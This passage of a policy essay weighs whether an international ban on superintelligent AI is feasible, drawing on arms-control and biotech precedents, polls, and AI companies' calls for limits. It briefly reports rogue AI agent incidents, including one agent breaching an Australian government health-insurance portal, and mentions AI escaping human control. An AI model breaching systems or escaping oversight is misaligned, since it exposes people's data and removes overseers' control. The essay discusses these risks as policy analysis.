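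The small number of leading developers is less reassuring when models can be downloaded. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, it cannot recall the copies. Suppose a leading laboratory reaches a dangerous level of capability and governments are alarmed enough to negotiate a treaty. If open models are six months behind and negotiations take two years, anyone with suitable chips could have that capability before the treaty entered into force. An earlier ban would reduce this problem because open models would not yet have reached that level.

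The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium has helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The scarcity of advanced chips similarly limits who can train the largest models. Restricting chips does less to control a model that already exists, and efficiency gains will let more developers reach any given level of capability. Fewer countries matter today for a ban on superintelligent AI than mattered for most of the precedents, but that advantage is temporary.

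### Alarm

Campaigners against blinding lasers had no victims to show, so they used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas, but campaigners against superintelligence can point to incidents involving its precursors. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, one of these agents breached an Australian government portal for health insurance data. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

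The public is worried too, at least in the United States. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

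The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website maintains that the main obstacle to a ban is that people do not understand the threat. The Quinnipiac result weakens the simplest version of that claim, since nearly three quarters of Americans are already worried and the country has no ban. But "somewhat concerned" may describe a mild, occasional worry, and people who think AI is moving too fast may want slower progress or better rules rather than a ban. The site is more convincing when it concedes that people associate AI with benign tools such as ChatGPT, whereas nuclear power suffered from its association with the bomb.

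People also get used to new technology. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses like a human, and that daily life carried on. Gas and expanding bullets disgusted people who had never used them, but it is hard to feel disgust at a product that helps with everyday tasks such as homework.

Opinion also differs by region. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A treaty would need support from both groups. Alarm about AI is already more widespread than alarm about blinding lasers was in 1995, when most people had never heard of them. But the laser campaign could succeed with much less public alarm because it only had to overcome weak demand for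 the weapon.

### Builders who ask for limits

The heads of AI companies now regularly ask for restrictions, whereas neither Lockheed Sanders nor Norinco asked governments to restrict its lasers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down together. Altman and Brockman wrote two months later that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds its own successors unsupervised.

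All of the developers are still building. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair to the company as a whole, because Pachocki had proposed a measure eight days earlier. But neither post gives a value that developers should not cross, so Pachocki is for now only inviting agreement on a limit. Larsen and colleagues also note that Pachocki names nobody to judge compliance.

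The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is the closest precedent, because the biologists valued the work they were restricting, as AI companies do. The biologists stopped first and then worked out the rules at a meeting they had already called for, while AI companies are trying to work out the rules as they continue. The biologists also had an easier task, because their pause was short and their main funder could enforce it. An AI company that stopped alone would lose customers and investors to competitors, and a shared pause would need all the serious competitors to join.

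The companies may mean what they say. A shared perplexity limit would constrain the leading developer most, because the others could keep improving until they reached it. OpenAI has an in-house model that scores better than anything it has released, so it has something to lose. A sceptic could answer that a company with an advantage in reinforcement learning would give up less than it appeared to, and that proposing a limit is an easy way to look responsible when rivals are unlikely to accept it. Both readings fit the evidence so far. A better test of a company's sincerity would be its response to a limit strict enough to stop a model it wants to train.

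The American government has not asked for such a number. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman has presented the talks on perplexity as a way to carry out the accord's promise of shared standards, so the accord could still lead to firmer rules.

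Most of these proposals are for "pacing" AI, which means choosing how fast it develops, rather than prohibiting it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) favours pacing over a pause because he fears the world would be in a worse position when development resumed, but he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. The difference matters to campaigners for a ban because a company that accepts a series of limits, each of which it may cross after meeting a milestone, has agreed to a route to superintelligence. Scientists set out a similar route for heritable gene editing in 2017 and 2018, when they described the conditions for clinical trials, and each technical advance since then has weakened the case for waiting.

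Still, the builders' attitude is an advantage few precedents had. Governments found it easier to ban blinding lasers when Perry's officers would not defend them. If AI companies say publicly that their product could escape human control, their lobbyists will find it harder to argue that no limit is needed, though they can still object to specific limits.

### Products on the way to the forbidden thing

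Superintelligence does not exist, so a ban on it would be preemptive, like a ban on cloning children or creating mirror bacteria. But more than a billion people use the precursors of superintelligence, whereas partly built mirror bacteria are not a commercial product.

Those precursors are also improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years measured as over the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, the part of training that a perplexity limit would not cover.

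Campaigners argue that a ban could leave existing AI products alone. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website says most people would hardly notice a ban, except that ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often". This is plausible for users, but less so for companies and their investors, who have paid for data centres because they expect better models. Unlike the would-be cloners of the 1990s, they would have a financial reason to fight a ban.

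AI has no boundary as clear as the one between editing an embryo and starting a pregnancy. Most of the work that makes the next model more useful to a programmer or a chemist also brings superintelligence closer, and each new model creates customers who would miss it. The nearest precedent is the balloon ban of 1899, which several leading air powers refused to renew in 1907, once airships had improved. AI is already closer to the stage aviation had reached in 1907 than to its stage in 1899.

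There may also be little time to agree on a ban. Sweden first asked for a ban on blinding lasers nine years before governments adopted one, and the Biological Weapons Convention took almost four years from the British proposal to signature. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down.
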